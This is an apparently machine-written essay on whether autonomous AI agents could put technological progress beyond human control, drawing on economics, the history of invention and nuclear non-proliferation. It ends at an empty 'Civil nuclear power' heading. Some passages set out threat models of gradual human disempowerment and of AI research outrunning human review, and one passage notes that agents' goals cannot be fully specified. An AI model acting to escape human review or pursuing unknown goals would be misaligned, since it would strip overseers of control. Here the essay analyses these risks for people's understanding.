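# Whether autonomous AI agents could put technological progress beyond human control

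## What the question asks and the argument in five steps

Control over technological progress is the ability of people, or the firms and governments they run, to decide whether, when, in what form and for whose benefit a society develops and uses a technology. Some writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will end that ability. They expect companies to build AI systems that can do whole jobs unaided, and employers to adopt them regardless of what any one employer prefers. Once these systems do most of the work, they argue, no government or public could redirect the economy or the technology behind it.

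The claim is about the overall course of technological progress. It could come true even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked, so it differs from the more familiar fear that an AI system will turn on its makers.

### One job done two ways

An assisting tool helps a worker produce more while the worker stays in charge of the task. An autonomous agent uses software or machines to pursue a goal over many steps, without a person approving each one.

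Collecting overdue payments at a wholesaler illustrates the difference between a tool and an agent. With a tool, a clerk opens the ledger, picks the customers to chase and asks the software to draft a letter to each. She corrects the drafts, sends them and decides who gets more time. With an agent, the manager gives one instruction, such as to bring overdue accounts below five percent of sales by the end of the quarter. The agent reads the ledger, writes to the customers, agrees instalment plans, records the payments and reports when the quarter ends. No person chooses the wording of the letters or which customers get more time.

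The limit on output also differs. A wholesaler using a tool can chase only as many debts as its clerks have time to oversee, whereas one using an agent is limited by compute (chips and computing time), and it can buy more of that in an afternoon. Tools can also eliminate jobs, if one clerk now does the work of three, but they leave somebody at the desk who understands the work and could refuse to do it, and that person matters later in the argument.

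Economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms use in production, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Developers, however, have increasingly aimed at systems that take a general instruction and then form and carry out a plan, including any buying, selling and contracting. One example, which the paper borrows from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The same AI model can serve as a tool or an agent, and many arrangements fall in between, such as an agent that must ask before it writes off a debt. Anyone who wants to know how far agents have spread therefore has to look at who approves which decisions, because product names are a poor guide.

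### What there is to control, and who might do it

The four decisions in the definition (whether, when, in what form, for whom) are separable in practice. A society can lose its say over whether a technology exists and keep a good deal of say over its form or over who gains from it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they started cleaning them up. By then nobody was seriously deciding whether to have cars, but regulators could still change what came out of the exhaust.

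The possible controllers differ in how much they can control. A firm decides when to release its own product and, within limits, what the product will do, but it cannot prevent the technology from existing if a rival can build it. A state can ban, license, tax or subsidise a technology inside its borders, but other states may still develop it. States acting together could overcome that problem if they can agree and check on one another. The public acts mostly through firms and states, by voting, buying, striking or refusing to do certain work.

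"Infeasible" needs splitting as well, because people use the word for three quite different situations.

- Control may be physically impossible, so that no combination of people could exercise it, however united. Recalling every copy of a widely downloaded open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone with enough compute can run it) probably comes close.
- Control may be too costly for any one actor. A firm or state that holds back alone loses sales or security to rivals that carry on, although all of them together could hold back at a price that each would accept. The loss that a firm or state expects in that position is competitive pressure.
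- Or nobody chooses to exercise control. Somebody could, at a bearable price, and doesn't, because the benefits are attractive or because too few people mind.

If stopping a technology is physically impossible, there is nothing more to discuss. If stopping is possible but puts anyone who does it alone at a disadvantage, it calls for an agreement and some way of verifying it. If only the will is missing, an accident or an election could supply it within weeks. A long list of technologies that nobody stopped fits all three cases about equally well, so it does little to show which one applies. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay from the company Mechanize, combines the first two cases by attributing the course of civilization to "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". This position is a form of technological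 determinism, the view that technology follows a course set by physical and economic facts, which human choices barely alter.

### The five steps

Stated as a chain, the argument that control could become infeasible goes like this:

1. Substitution: for most jobs, agents become able to replace workers, at lower cost or in far greater volume.
2. Competition: firms and states that decline to use agents lose ground to those that use them, so declining stops being a real option.
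3. Loss of leverage: employers and governments no longer depend on people's work, and a strike or a threat to quit loses its force. This is one part of what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace people in them.
4. Research outrunning review: AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build still better ones (recursive self-improvement), and results arrive faster than people can check them.
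5. Cost of reversal: the staff, skills and suppliers that the old way of working needed have gone, and going back becomes too costly even for those who would like to.

The argument depends mostly on the substitution step. If agents stay too unreliable to take over whole jobs, a firm that declines them loses little, workers keep their bargaining power, and human researchers go on checking each other's results. The competition step requires agents to offer a large advantage, since a firm can often survive a rival whose costs are two percent lower. The loss of leverage step requires both capable agents and employers who have deployed them widely, because a machine that could replace a clerk but hasn't reduces her bargaining power without eliminating it.

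Research could outrun review even if the wholesaler's clerks had lost nothing. This would require substitution in one occupation, AI research, and competition among the few companies that do it, because a company without rivals could wait for its reviewers to catch up. So there are two routes to the conclusion. The route through the wider labour market would probably be slow and would show up in employment statistics, while the route through a handful of laboratories might be quick and would be hard for outsiders to see.

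Both routes depend on the final step, which is that reversal would be too hard. Without that step, the earlier ones describe a bad period from which a country could recover by accepting some losses.

None of the steps requires an agent to disobey its instructions. Suppose ten wholesalers compete, and each owner would rather keep the clerks as long as the other nine do. One switches to agents and cuts prices, and the rest follow within a year or two. Every agent has followed its instructions, but none of the ten owners wanted this outcome. Unreliable agents would make matters worse, and Hadfield and Koh give a reason to expect some: developers can't completely specify the goals of the systems they train, so nobody can be sure what a given agent is optimising. Even if developers fully solved that problem, competition would still push the ten wholesalers to replace their clerks.

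### Why changing course gets harder

Of the five steps, the cost of reversal has the longest history outside AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what to change. Later the effects are plain, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or lead in petrol. Decades later everybody could see them, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

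Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Croy objects, it seems rightly, that ease of correction costs money, and that a developer who can predict nothing about the coming mistakes cannot tell how much to buy. In a race to be first in a market, buying very little may even be reasonable. Croy would rather give up the premise of total ignorance, because people can usually predict something, and would have them keep at least some easily corrected options among those they develop.

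Regulation since 1980 has also worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real, but that control has not always failed. Regulators did well where a new technology did harm by a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant. They also did well with civil aviation and, according to the article, nuclear power, where competent operators ran a limited number of facilities or standard designs and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Risks are harder to control when they depend on how people respond to an innovation, or when they come from capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. AI agents for general office work seem to fit both descriptions fairly closely.

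Collingridge explained why change becomes expensive but offered no way to calculate the expense. The economist Brian Arthur provided one with a model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of the buyers lean towards A and half towards B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Puffert's *Path Dependence* adapts numbers from Arthur's later work to illustrate this. When neither technology has any users, a buyer gets a payoff of 10 from the favoured one and 8 from the other. Every ten earlier users of a technology add 1 to its payoff.

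At first, buyers follow their own taste. Suppose that, by chance, A reaches 50 users while B has 20. A buyer who leans towards B now gets 12 from B and 13 from A, so she takes A, which makes A better still for the next person. Any lead of more than 20 users has this effect, for either technology. Such a lead will eventually occur, because the gap wanders like a running count of heads against tails. On these numbers it takes about 440 buyers on average. After that, nobody picks the technology that is behind. Neither technology was better than the other, and the order in which buyers arrived decided which one won. This is lock-in, a state that has become too hard to leave, even for those who would prefer another.

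Arthur's other version is more worrying. All buyers now agree about the payoffs, and B starts lower but climbs faster:

| Earlier users of the technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first buyer chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. Every later buyer also chooses A, so B never gets a user. After 90 purchases, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 after the same number.

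A sponsor could prevent this by making up the difference for early buyers of B, with 6 for the first, 5.7 for the second, and so on through the twentieth, for a total of 63. After that, B's payoff matches that of an unused A, and B needs no more subsidy. If the sponsor waits until A has 90 users, B has to match a payoff of 19. That takes fifty buyers and about 383 in subsidies, six times as much, and if the sponsor stops halfway, the next buyer goes back to A. Arthur likewise concluded that small subsidies fail after lock-in and that the best time for policy to influence the process is at the beginning.

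How often this happens in real economies is disputed, and Arthur left the question open. Railway gauge is one of the better examples. More than half of the world's routes use a width of 4 feet 8½ inches, which George Stephenson carried over from coal tramways near Newcastle, although engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that harmful lock-in persists where people could have fixed it. They argue that anyone who foresees B's advantage can profit from it, for instance by selling B below cost at first and raising the price later. If arranging the switch would cost more than it gained, they add, the better outcome was never really available.

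Puffert answers that people usually lack foresight when a technology is new, which is also Collingridge's point, and that a debate about total efficiency leaves out who wins and who loses. The second reply matters more for AI agents. An economy locked in to agents might produce more than any alternative, and so pass Liebowitz and Margolis's test, even though most people in it had lost their say over its direction.

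Arthur's model supports the step about the difficulty of reversal, but it also counts against determinism, because before lock-in the outcome depends on small events, and so on choices. This holds only where agents and tools are reasonably closely matched. If agents are better than tools for every buyer from the start and improve just as fast, everyone will choose agents, whatever order they buy in. Whether the two are closely matched probably varies from job to job.

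### What to ask of an attempt at control

Past and present attempts to steer a technology can test the five steps, but only if we account for how the attempts differ. It matters who tried to control what, since a company delaying its own product has a much easier task than a group of states trying to bind one another. The means matter because promises, laws and control over the supply of chips fail in different ways. Duration separates two of the four decisions, because a restriction that held for five years and then collapsed gave people control over when but not whether. It also matters who gave up what, since a government that gives up something it hardly wanted shows very little about whether it could give up something its rivals were using to get ahead.

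## The Mechanize essay and its claim that full automation is inevitable

Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, and their October 2025 essay ends by inviting software engineers to work there. The essay's conclusion serves their commercial interest, because an engineer who believes that somebody will build worker-replacing agents anyway has one less reason to refuse the job, though that interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

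Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nature fixes which technologies are possible and which must come before which. People discover them in that order and have little say in it.
2. If a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, bans can delay it but cannot keep it away.
3. AI agents that do whole jobs will have such an advantage over tools that help workers.
4. Somebody will therefore build the agents, and anyone else can only choose between building them sooner and waiting for others to do it.

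Barnett and his co-founders add that full automation would be good, since it could bring abundance, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Their case for hurrying depends on these benefits, because if something is inevitable and bad, it makes sense to delay it, as people do with death. The claim of inevitability adds only that refusing won't stop automation.

Barnett has been gloomier about those benefits. In *Technocalvinism*, a rebuttal published the same month, Drago quotes Barnett's guess from earlier in 2025 that there is a one in three chance of human wages crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. People would then have to live on investments, state support or charity. Drago has a stake too, since his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI models meant to work for individual users.

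### What simultaneous invention shows

Barnett and his co-founders support their claim that discoveries come in a fixed order with inventions that two people made at almost the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, neither knowing of the other, each found that an electric current will extract aluminium from aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite, which is how the industry still smelts it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly the same telephone, Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such double discoveries were the normal pattern in science. A more recent example concerns only timing.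 Barnett and his co-founders infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train the language model GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

These cases show that prerequisites set the earliest date for an invention, and that several people may reach it soon after. But two people can find the same thing at once only if both are already looking. All of these inventors were free to look and stood to profit, so the cases can't show what happens when a society discourages the search. They do show that one inventor who abstains achieves little, but not that restraint by everybody is impossible. If Hall had taken up another trade, the world would have got the same process from Héroult.

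The examples are also hand-picked. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that a list of twin discoveries, such as the nearly 150 that Ogburn and Thomas compiled in 1922, shows only that they can happen. Finding out how often requires counting them against all discoveries, and Clancy reviews several attempts:

- In a survey of 1,947 academics in 1966, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent.
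- Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model in one database before publication. There, 2.9 percent of the proteins had more than one team working on them independently.
- The US patent office issued 1,329 decisions on competing claims to the same invention between 1998 and 2014, against about 6.3 million successful applications, or 0.02 percent.

Clancy then estimates how long it would take somebody else to publish an idea if its discoverer dropped it. If the chance of that happening is 3 percent each year, there is a 54 percent chance (0.97^20) that nobody will have published it after 20 years. At 2 percent a year, the chance is 67 percent. On those figures, most ideas would go more than 20 years without a second inventor.

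This weakens Merton's general claim more than the case about AI. The calculation treats all ideas alike, but Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. Several rich companies are trying to build agents that replace workers, and if one dropped out, the others would probably still succeed. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said that researchers had the main ideas for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make much use of them. If they had missed those ideas, he said, cheap computing would later have let any doctoral student try them. On this view, the window for a breakthrough opens when the necessary computing becomes affordable and closes once it is so cheap that somebody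 is bound to stumble on the idea.

Clancy describes two harder tests, in which groups of researchers couldn't read each other's work. During the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent relative to the years before, and the two sides' topics, judged by the titles of their papers, drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up fields that Americans had hardly worked on. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. So researchers who start with the same knowledge don't simply make the same discoveries in parallel. Clancy adds that it is much less clear that the reunion dramatically improved the quality of mathematics as a whole.

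Clancy takes a middle position in a longer essay, *Are technologies inevitable*. The number of possible technologies is enormous, because new ones combine old ones, and people explore the possibilities haphazardly. Early leads also tend to grow, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. On the other hand, the useful combinations may be few, and people can reach the same law of nature by many routes. Clancy concludes that policy can probably greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms turn up eventually. That seems about right, and it is much weaker than the claim by Barnett and his co-founders that people will end up with "roughly the same technologies" in much the same order and manner, whatever they choose now.

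### The Aztecs, the Spanish and the wheel

The other evidence for a fixed order comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztec empire in 1519, its people had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet the essay points out that both societies irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on rectangular grids around public plazas, used money and the number zero, and wore dyed cotton. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and his co-founders draw a parallel with biology, where vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved similar camera-like eyes. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

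One could make an equally long list for the opposite case, starting with the ships that brought Cortés. The wheel is a particularly awkward example for the essay, which lists it among the things that distant civilizations invented independently. As Drago notes, people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long, but travelled them on foot. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or used wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas, which they used to carry loads but never to pull carts. He also mentions an astronomical calculating machine that Greeks built in the second century BC, which nobody matched for complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD.

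Barnett and his co-founders could reply that they wrote "roughly", and that Mexico City uses wheels today. But Europeans introduced those wheels, so their use doesn't show whether the Aztecs would have developed them alone. If the time allowed is unlimited, no missing technology can ever count against the claim.

A fairer test would fix the list of technologies beforehand and look at many societies. *Rise of the war machines* comes close. It statistically analyses key military technologies in pre-industrial societies over almost 10,000 years. The strong predictors of change were the size of the world's population, the connections between regions, and enabling advances such as ironworking and horse riding. A state's own population, territory and sophistication of government played no major role. For weapons, this supports Barnett and his co-founders by suggesting that individual states mattered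 little. It gives less support to their argument about independent convergence, because connections between regions would matter if people copied their neighbours.

### Bans, and technologies with no substitute

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held some technologies back. They think Americans could nearly end nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do the same job at almost the same price. They expect restrictions to fail when a technology has no close substitute, as they think happened with nuclear weapons and encryption. They set aside human cloning, which nobody has developed, because they think it is too slow to bring any advantage.

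Two of the essay's older cases support a narrower claim than the one it makes. Catholic monarchies of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored printers, and Protestantism grew anyway. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. But neither Britain nor the monarchies tried to do without the technology. Britain used the machines at home and wanted to stop foreigners having them, while the monarchs objected to some of what the presses printed. A country that tries to keep an advantage for itself gives every rival a reason to break the ban. An agreement under which everyone goes without the technology would not start with that problem, although it would have others.

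Drago complains more generally that the rule can't be proved wrong, because a technology's advantage can be called decisive if people take it up and small if they don't. In *No True Scotland*, Maas raises a related difficulty, that anyone who argues about technology from history must first settle which cases count. Barnett and his co-founders could meet Drago's complaint by naming a threshold in advance, for example that no country will go 30 years without a technology that halves the cost of a tenth of its economy. That claim could be tested against history. Agents that replaced most workers would clear almost any such threshold, so this part of the argument would hold for AI if the claim about agents and tools does.

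Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. For a long time there was no good substitute for fossil fuels. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power while both were still uncompetitive, and now both can compete on price. Barnett and his co-founders would probably reply that energy is the field where they admit substitutes exist, but people created this substitute deliberately, at a loss, over decades, much like the sponsor in Arthur's model who pays early buyers of the technology that is behind. Which technologies lack substitutes therefore depends partly on what people chose to fund.

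### Dafoe's account of competition

Barnett and colleagues call economic incentives unavoidable but say little about what enforces them. Dafoe had proposed a mechanism in 2015, in academic work on technological determinism, and he explained it in the interview with 80,000 Hours. No group has to use a new technology, and many may ignore it. But if one group adopts it and gains wealth or military strength, the others come under pressure to adopt it too or gradually lose resources to that group. Over a long enough period, most surviving societies will be ones that adopted powerful technologies, whatever their people would have preferred. Bertram had similarly argued in *International Competition in Historical Materialism* that history moves towards more advanced technology because such technology raises a society's chance of surviving economic and military conflict.

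Competitive pressure can work without a war or a bankruptcy. Dafoe compares it to aircraft design, where engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel so they don't have to crash an aeroplane to learn that the wing fails. Generals and company directors likewise imagine defeat and adopt the technology to avoid it. This makes the pressure hard to observe, because historians find only people who sincerely believe in modernising.

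Dafoe looked for a society that had given up a technology and found Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years. By his account, the government gathered the gunsmiths together and paid them a stipend not to make guns, until the skill was lost. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships that could move upwind without sails, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe takes a milder example from the historian Thomas Hughes, the British preference for small local power stations. These suited local democracy and lasted until the Second World War, when the extra cost became too great and Britain moved towards a national grid.

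The mechanism holds only under certain conditions. The technology has to bring an advantage in wealth or force, someone has to adopt it, and the adopter has to be able to reach those who haven't. The sea protected Japan for two centuries, but a kingdom on the Asian steppe would have had no such protection. The time scale also matters. Researchers who study a few years closely usually conclude that individuals and ideas decided the outcome, while those who study centuries find patterns that no individual chose, and Dafoe thinks both can be right. He also grants that military competition has weakened in modern times, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence politics in most countries.

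For AI, the condition that somebody adopts it seems the most important. Japan had to give way because others had industrialised. If every state able to build advanced agents held back, there would be no outsider to punish them for it until one of them defected. Dafoe's account therefore explains why restraint by one country tends not to last, but gives less reason to think that restraint by all of them must fail. It does suggest that they would need a way to catch a defector early.

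### How much "only delay" gives away

Barnett and colleagues write that attempts to steer technology "will only delay the inevitable", though they allow that delaying or regulating a technology's use may be possible. So in their view, people cannot decide whether to have a technology, but they can largely decide when to have it and partly decide what form it takes.

Even if a technology can only be delayed, the delay can matter a lot. The Tokugawa policy only delayed the gun, but the delay lasted ten generations. With agents, even a decade might give a country time to change its tax system, workers near retirement time to finish their careers, and researchers time to learn how to check what the agents do. The order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as the date. Dafoe's example for 80,000 Hours was the seat belt, which people could in principle have invented before the car, so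 that the first drivers had it. Choosing a better order is called differential technological development. Dafoe warns that this is hard, because someone has to identify two workable routes and then foresee where each one leads, and anyone who can reliably do the first could make a fortune from it.

Barnett and his co-founders answer that if automated research would produce cures, people will die waiting for them if it is delayed. This is a serious argument against waiting, but people can only act on it if they are able to choose whether to wait. By making it, Barnett and his co-founders give up their claim that people have no choice.

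### Why agents would beat tools

Barnett and colleagues base their case against tools on an example about cleaning rooms. One could give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, or build a humanoid robot that cleans the room alone. A cleaner with a tool must still be in each room, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, although they accept that AI will mostly assist workers in the short run.

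The example shows that robots can multiply without limit, but a buyer also cares about the price. Suppose a cleaner with a good vacuum does 10 rooms a day, earns $150 and uses $10 worth of equipment, so each room costs $16. A robot that cleans 8 rooms a day is worth buying only if it costs less than $128 a day to own and run.

| Daily cost of the robot | Cost per room with the robot | Highest daily wage at which the cleaner matches it |
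|---|---|---|
| $200 | $25.00 | $240 |
| $100 | $12.50 | $115 |
| $40 | $5.00 | $40 |

At $200 a day the robot goes unused, however many the factory could make. At $100 the cleaner can keep her job by taking a pay cut, and at $40 she probably can't live on what is left, an outcome Barnett gave a one in three chance within 20 years. Better tools would help her compete. If a new machine let her clean 20 rooms a day for the same combined cost of wages and equipment, each room would cost $8, and the robot would have to cost less than $64 a day to undercut her. The long-run claim therefore assumes that the price of agents will fall faster than tools can raise what a worker produces.

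Drago bets that tools that help workers will outcompete agents that replace them, at least for a long while. He argues that more people will want tools that keep them employed than there are companies that want to replace staff, and that a product with more customers improves faster and gets cheaper, as solar panels did. But his argument rests partly on how poor agents were in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. A bigger problem for it is that tools and agents mostly run on the same models. A tool good enough to tell a clerk what to do at every step is nearly an agent already, and an employer who stops requiring her approval saves her salary. Drago warns that the market for tools could collapse once enough of its customers have lost their jobs, which is why he wants people to build the tools now.

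### Whether policy can change what companies invent

In a column in the Gulf Times, Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argues that the industry can still choose between AI advisers, which leave the decision with a person, and autonomous agents, which decide on the person's behalf. He expects a focus on autonomous agents to automate more jobs and end any hope of widely shared prosperity.

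His main example is a bargain between a supplier and a buyer. Most people won't push every negotiation to the edge of collapse, partly because they lack the nerve and partly to protect their reputation. A buyer could train an agent that always does, and the supplier, knowing that pleading is useless, might have to accept a terrible price. Once both sides have such agents, each will wait for the other to give in, and some deals that would have benefited both will fall through. A human with an AI adviser could ignore the advice to hold out.

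This is a good reason to prefer advisers, but it doesn't show that buyers will choose them. The first buyer to use a ruthless agent gains from it, and the loss comes only when everybody has one. Barnett and his co-founders could use the same example to illustrate how competition makes people adopt things they would be better off without.

Acemoglu's research on directed technical change bears more closely on whether full automation is inevitable. He treats the direction of innovation as a response to incentives. Companies develop what they expect to sell, and their expectations depend on a product's price and market size. Taxes, subsidies and public research budgets alter both. Erik Brynjolfsson made a related argument about AI in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, named after the test that a machine passes by imitating a person. He argued that researchers, managers and policymakers all have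 too much incentive to imitate workers and too little to build machines that let people do new things. Workers whom machines replace lose bargaining power, and with it the political influence they would need to change those incentives, which makes the trap hard to escape.

A payroll tax could lead an employer to replace a worker with an agent. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 and her employer pays another 20 percent in payroll tax, while an agent that does the same work costs $55,000 untaxed. The employer compares $60,000 with $55,000 and buys the agent, although the clerk would have been cheaper without the tax. Investors notice the sale and put more money into agents. If the government taxed both equally, or neither, the clerk would keep her job and investors would put that money elsewhere. If the agent cost $5,000, however, no tax that a government is likely to impose would save her job,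 and Barnett and his co-founders expect prices to end up near that level. They would add that a country that taxed its agents heavily would fall behind one that didn't. Policy therefore has the most influence while the worker and the agent cost about the same, which is a reason to use it early.

### Single decisions, and who owns the machines

Some critics of the essay object that history often depends on a few people. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five incoming American missiles, judged it a false alarm and declined to report an attack. He was right, and a more obedient officer might have started a nuclear war. Barnett and his co-founders could reply that Petrov affected whether people survived to use their technology, but not which technologies were possible, and that the survivors of a war would eventually have developed the same ones. That reply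 is consistent, but it means that "inevitable" automation could be centuries away.

Drago's examples from AI include Google's decision to publish the design of the transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models), the wealthy donors who funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which most people inside the company did not expect to succeed. He credits such choices with bringing general AI decades closer. His evidence is that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020, but this doesn't show that these choices changed their forecasts. As compute got cheaper, someone else might have done the same within a few years.

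Individual decisions probably matter more in some settings than in others. *Contingency and History* (2022) compares historical trajectories that withstand disturbance with fragile ones, and identifies the rise of command-and-control institutions as an important source of contingency. In such institutions, one order can bind thousands of people, so a different order can change a great deal. A handful of companies and governments direct the most advanced AI work, so its course may be easier to change than the course of a technology that millions of small firms adopt one by one.

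Other critics accept that automation is coming but argue that who will benefit is still undecided. Even if nobody can stop the machines, people can still decide how fast to deploy them, where, and above all who owns them. This argument is compatible with nearly everything in the essay, and it concerns the part of control that most people would feel in their daily lives. Mechanize's founders argue in a later post, which Drago quotes, that rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale even though the wealthy would rather they didn't, so full automation should leave most people far better off than they are now. Drago replies that citizens have done badly in many oil states, where the government lives on oil revenue and doesn't need their work, and that where citizens have done better, they could usually threaten the government. The founders' forecast therefore assumes that people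 would keep enough political power to insist on their share after their work is no longer needed.

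## Attempts to hold back nuclear weapons, encryption and human cloning

Barnett and colleagues think people can forgo a technology only if it has a good substitute or its advantages take decades to arrive. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because no conventional weapon comes close to their power and a state benefits as soon as it has its first nuclear weapon. If the rule holds, most states able to build them should have done so by now.

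### Why only nine states have the bomb

Around 1960 most experts expected nuclear weapons to spread widely. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, observed that every country able to make atomic weapons had so far done so, according to Carl Robichaud's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* in Asterisk. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, President Kennedy feared that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to 10 by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. Today there are nine, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

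The gap between 25 and nine overstates what policy achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen without one. Levite (2019) adds that analysts, then and since, attributed nuclear ambitions to governments that had little or no wish for the bomb. A secret study that Kennedy had received a month earlier allows a fairer comparison, because it listed eight specific states that might go nuclear by 1973. China and Israel had done so by then, India exploded a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads, which it dismantled in 1989. The other four, Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden, never built any.

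Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. Some of the 31 probably never had much interest in the weapons, but seven governments launched a programme and stopped before acquiring any that were deliverable. Lack of means doesn't explain the low total either, since Pakistan and North Korea succeeded and about two dozen countries keep some of the capability in reserve.

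Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members that had already tested a weapon promised to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline, and not to share the technology. The other members promised not to acquire weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return they could get help with civil nuclear power. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. France and China stayed outside it, as did several states with active weapons programmes.

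India's nuclear test in 1974 led the exporting countries to tighten their controls by listing equipment that they would sell only to buyers who accepted inspection. This worked because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a state can make those only in specialised plants. The controls focus on the material because the design had leaked long before.

Inspectors see mainly what a government declares, so they can miss a covert programme. Iraq ran one until the Gulf War of 1991, and the IAEA responded with stricter rules that 140 states have accepted. Civil reactors seem to have helped the inspectors, although many people had feared that reactors would spread nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civil programme makes a secret military one more likely to be detected and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

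The United States also offered to protect its allies if they did not build their own nuclear weapons. Researchers disagree about how well this worked. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, find that guarantees make allies significantly less inclined to build nuclear weapons. Lanoszka, in *Atomic Assurance*, thinks alliances help less than people suppose, and that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a weapons program than to stop one that has started. Both findings could be true if guarantees work mainly before an ally starts a program.

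Governments also tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons with force and sanctions. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that Washington used this whole range of tools, from treaties to preventive attack, on both friends and enemies for seven decades.

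Nine countries behaved as the rule predicts. To explain the others, Barnett and his co-founders could say that the bomb offers most states little, or that an ally's protection is a substitute for it. Both replies have some merit. But if the first is right, the size of an advantage depends on a country's situation and politics, and if the second is right, a government can create a substitute where none existed. Neither explains very well why Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, decided against the bomb after seriously considering it.

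The controls did much less to restrain the states that already had nuclear weapons. Governments acting together had a large influence on which other states acquired the weapons, but almost no influence on whether the weapons existed. Robichaud notes that when the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union were still targeting each other with 57,000 weapons.

Governments also have to keep working to retain their say over nuclear weapons. SIPRI reports that the May 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Dalton (2026) lists Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea among the American allies where people now publicly debate getting their own nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened it with attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA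 can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reported that in the same month the clerical assembly that chooses Iran's supreme leader asked the authorities to study leaving the treaty, though Iran was still a member. If Iran left and built a weapon, others might follow, and a restraint that has lasted more than half a century could break down quickly.

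### Civil nuclear power

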